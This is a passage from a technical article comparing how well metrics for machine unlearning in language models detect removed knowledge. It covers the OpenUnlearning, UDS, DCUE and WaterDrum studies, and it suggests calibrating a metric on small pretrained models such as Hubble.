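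Second, they calculated compression robustness from a forgetting score instead of a knowledge score. Suppose compression doubles a model's knowledge score from 0.05 to 0.10. Robustness is 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5 by *OpenUnlearning*'s formula. If the forgetting score is 1 minus the knowledge score, it falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and robustness is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. BLEU's compression score of 0.998 therefore can't be compared with ROUGE's 0.93 in the 2025 study.

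Third, the models may have had little knowledge to recover. In the same paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the model trained on everything and the retrained model gave similar answers about the forget set, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.24 and 0.21 and accuracies of 39% and 37% on classification questions. However, they gave the correct answers different probabilities, 0.50 and 0.25. If training on the forget set barely changes what a model writes, relearning will probably change the written answers of unlearned and retrained models by similar amounts, and any metric based on those answers will look robust.

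A metric can also get a fairly high overall score while barely detecting the knowledge. Accuracy on classification questions had a faithfulness of only 0.60 but an overall score of 0.74, because its robustness was 0.95. If faithfulness were rescaled so that chance counted as zero, BLEU would still rank first, at about 0.90, but ROUGE would fall from second to fourth. The KS distance between truth-ratio distributions would rise from fourth to second. It had the highest faithfulness, 0.99, but it requires a retrained model.

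Chen and colleagues warn that the ranking of metrics may change with other models, datasets, forget set sizes and test procedures, and the three studies support that warning. Extraction strength did well in both text studies, which is some evidence that it works for short factual answers in small text models. Someone working with another kind of model or data should repeat the test rather than adopt the metric that ranked first elsewhere.

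### From test models to deployed models

All three studies compared the metrics on models of one or seven billion parameters, with facts added by fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining can be harder to remove, and a larger model may score higher without ever having seen the forget set. *OpenUnlearning* acknowledges that its benchmarks may not reflect how models learn and unlearn in practice, and calls for tests in more settings.

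Faithfulness also tests an easier distinction than the one developers face. It compares models that saw all the facts with models that saw none, whereas an unlearned model may have lost some facts and partly retained others. Suppose a metric gives 0.1 to every model that never saw the facts and 0.9 to any model that saw at least a few of them. Its AUC is 1, but it would give the same score to a method that removed 90% of the knowledge and one that removed 10%. The AUC is also 1 if every model that saw the facts scores 0.31 and every model that didn't scores 0.30, but ordinary noise would then hide any partial progress.

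Lee, Kim and Jo tested UDS on some intermediate cases, using models trained on only part of the forget set. The test also worked on larger models, where a model that had never seen half of the set scored 0.48 at three billion parameters and 0.46 at eight billion, close to the ideal 0.5. This is good evidence that UDS can measure how many facts are missing. But these models had either trained on a fact normally or never seen it, so the experiment does not test UDS on facts that unlearning has weakened.

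Neither group contains unlearned models, so faithfulness also doesn't measure whether a metric can detect some of the most common unlearning failures. A model that refuses to answer or writes nonsense may get the same low score as one that never saw the data, and an over-unlearned model can score even lower. A metric that can't distinguish any of these failures from real forgetting could still have a faithfulness of 1.

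### Whether robustness measures the metric or the method

Suppose a model trained to refuse has an extraction strength of 0.05. After relearning, its score rises to 0.60, while the retrained model's rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The metric's relearning robustness is the retrained model's increase divided by the other model's, 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.09. But the low score before relearning was accurate, since the model would not complete the text at that point. The score rose because the unlearning method had left the knowledge in place and relearning changed the model.

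The low score counts against extraction strength as evidence that a model has lost the knowledge, but not as evidence that the model won't disclose it. *Erased, but Not Gone* similarly accepts tests of a model's outputs as measures of what the model predicts and leaks to users, but not as the only evidence that the forget set no longer influences the model.

*OpenUnlearning* defends its approach by noting that relearning and compression require access to the weights and additional computation, which an auditor may not have. A metric that predicts the results of those tests without running them would be valuable. On this view, a metric's robustness is how well it predicts recovery, and the measured robustness depends on which unlearning methods are tested. If every method removed knowledge thoroughly, even a superficial metric would look robust.

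The rule for excluding models makes metrics even harder to compare. Each metric determines which models count as unlearned, so two metrics' robustness scores can come from different sets of models. If a metric wrongly counts many models as unlearned, their recovery partly reflects the metric's error. To separate this error from the effect of the methods, researchers could also report robustness on the models that every metric counted as unlearned.

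### Practicality, exactness and robustness

Miao and colleagues proposed different criteria when they introduced DCUE, their metric that corrects a comparison with an earlier checkpoint. Practicality means that the metric does not need a retrained model. Exactness has two parts:

positive exactness = 1 − |retrained model's score − best possible score| ÷ range

negative exactness = 1 − |original model's score − worst possible score| ÷ range

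Robustness is 1 minus the change in the score, again divided by the range, after an update that does not involve the forget set. The updates tested were unlearning other data, fine-tuning on new data, and both together. The table gives the results for Llama2-7B on a modified version of TOFU.

| Metric | Works without a retrained model | Positive exactness | Negative exactness | Robustness to unlearning other data | Robustness to fine-tuning |
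|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE on direct questions | Yes | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Yes | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Forget quality | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| PrivLeak | No | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DCUE | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Practicality is a useful criterion that the other studies leave out of their scores. UDS, for example, ranked first in 2026 even though it needs a retrained model.

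Exactness is less informative. Forget quality and PrivLeak automatically score 1 for positive exactness because both compare the retrained model with itself. ROUGE scores lower because the retrained model gets 0.34 and the formula treats zero as the best result, although an evaluator who knew this floor could allow for it. A metric that always gave retrained models 0.3 and original models 0.5 would have perfect faithfulness but poor exactness.

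DCUE's perfect exactness covers only the two extremes, and p-values are poor at measuring partial unlearning. With 400 core tokens, a corrected distance of 0.50 gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴³, and a distance of 0.25 gives about 10⁻¹¹. Both round to zero on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model halfway to its target would look the same as one that had forgotten nothing.

Miao and colleagues measured robustness only on the retrained model, which was never trained on the forget set and so has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. This is an advantage over the relearning and compression tests, because any change in the model's score after an unrelated update cannot be due to the unlearning method. But the test doesn't show whether DCUE would pass a model that retains the knowledge but doesn't reveal it in its outputs. The test may also be unfair to the forget quality metric, whose score fell sharply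 after the model unlearned other data. The updated model no longer had the same training history as its reference, so a fairer comparison would apply the same update to both.

*WaterDrum* (2025) adds a criterion for partial unlearning, which is that a metric's score should be calibrated to how incomplete the unlearning is. It also requires the metric to separate models influenced by the data from retrained ones, and to work without a retrained model. Its own metric uses watermarks in the data owner's text. In its tests, this metric clearly separated the two kinds of model even when the retained data included text with the same meaning as the forget set, while truth ratio did not. The owner has to add the watermark before anyone trains on the text, so the method does not work for data that a model has already learned.

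### Calibrating a metric on small models

A team that cannot retrain its deployed model can still train small models with and without the relevant data and test a metric on them. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) have already published suitable models for testing metrics on knowledge from pretraining. They pretrained models of one and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each model, they trained a second one in the same way but inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into its data. They chose at random how often each text appeared, from 0 to 256 times, and removed matching documents from the web text so that the counts would be accurate.

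These models provide a graded scale that TOFU lacks. The model without insertions gives the floor for the same texts, and a good metric's score should generally rise with the number of copies. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the dataset. Taken literally, this would make 16 copies in 100 billion tokens equivalent to about 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. Models can also forget text that appeared only early in training. A team should therefore try to match both the relative frequency and the timing of a real document's appearances, although it may not know either.

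Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a large model has unlearned its articles. A team could calibrate extraction strength in five steps:

1. Choose small models similar to the deployed one, and insert comparable articles at several frequencies. Train matching models without them, using several random seeds.
2. Apply a range of unlearning methods to the models that saw the articles. Include some models that refuse, some that are over-unlearned and some that are badly damaged.
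3. Record the scores of the models that never saw the articles. Their range is the estimated floor, and the other models show which kinds of failure the metric misses.
4. Set a pass mark, then check it on models, articles and unlearning methods that played no part in choosing it.
5. Repeat the test at several model sizes to see whether the floor or the pass mark moves.

The third step needs many models. Even if none of 30 models that never saw the articles exceeds the pass mark, the true false alarm rate could be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

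The fifth step matters because the same training history can produce different scores at different model sizes. A model that had never seen a tenth of TOFU's forget set had a UDS of 0.15 at one billion parameters but 0.10 at eight billion. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest a UDS of 0.77 as the threshold for successful unlearning, but they derived it only from one-billion-parameter models.

Suppose models that never saw the articles have an extraction strength of up to 0.15 at one billion parameters, 0.18 at three billion and 0.22 at eight billion. If a deployed model with 70 billion parameters scores 0.60, it has very probably retained some of the text, because otherwise the highest score for models that never saw the articles would have to rise much faster with size than it did between one and eight billion parameters. A score of 0.25 would be much harder to interpret, since a model of that size might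 reach it without having seen the articles.
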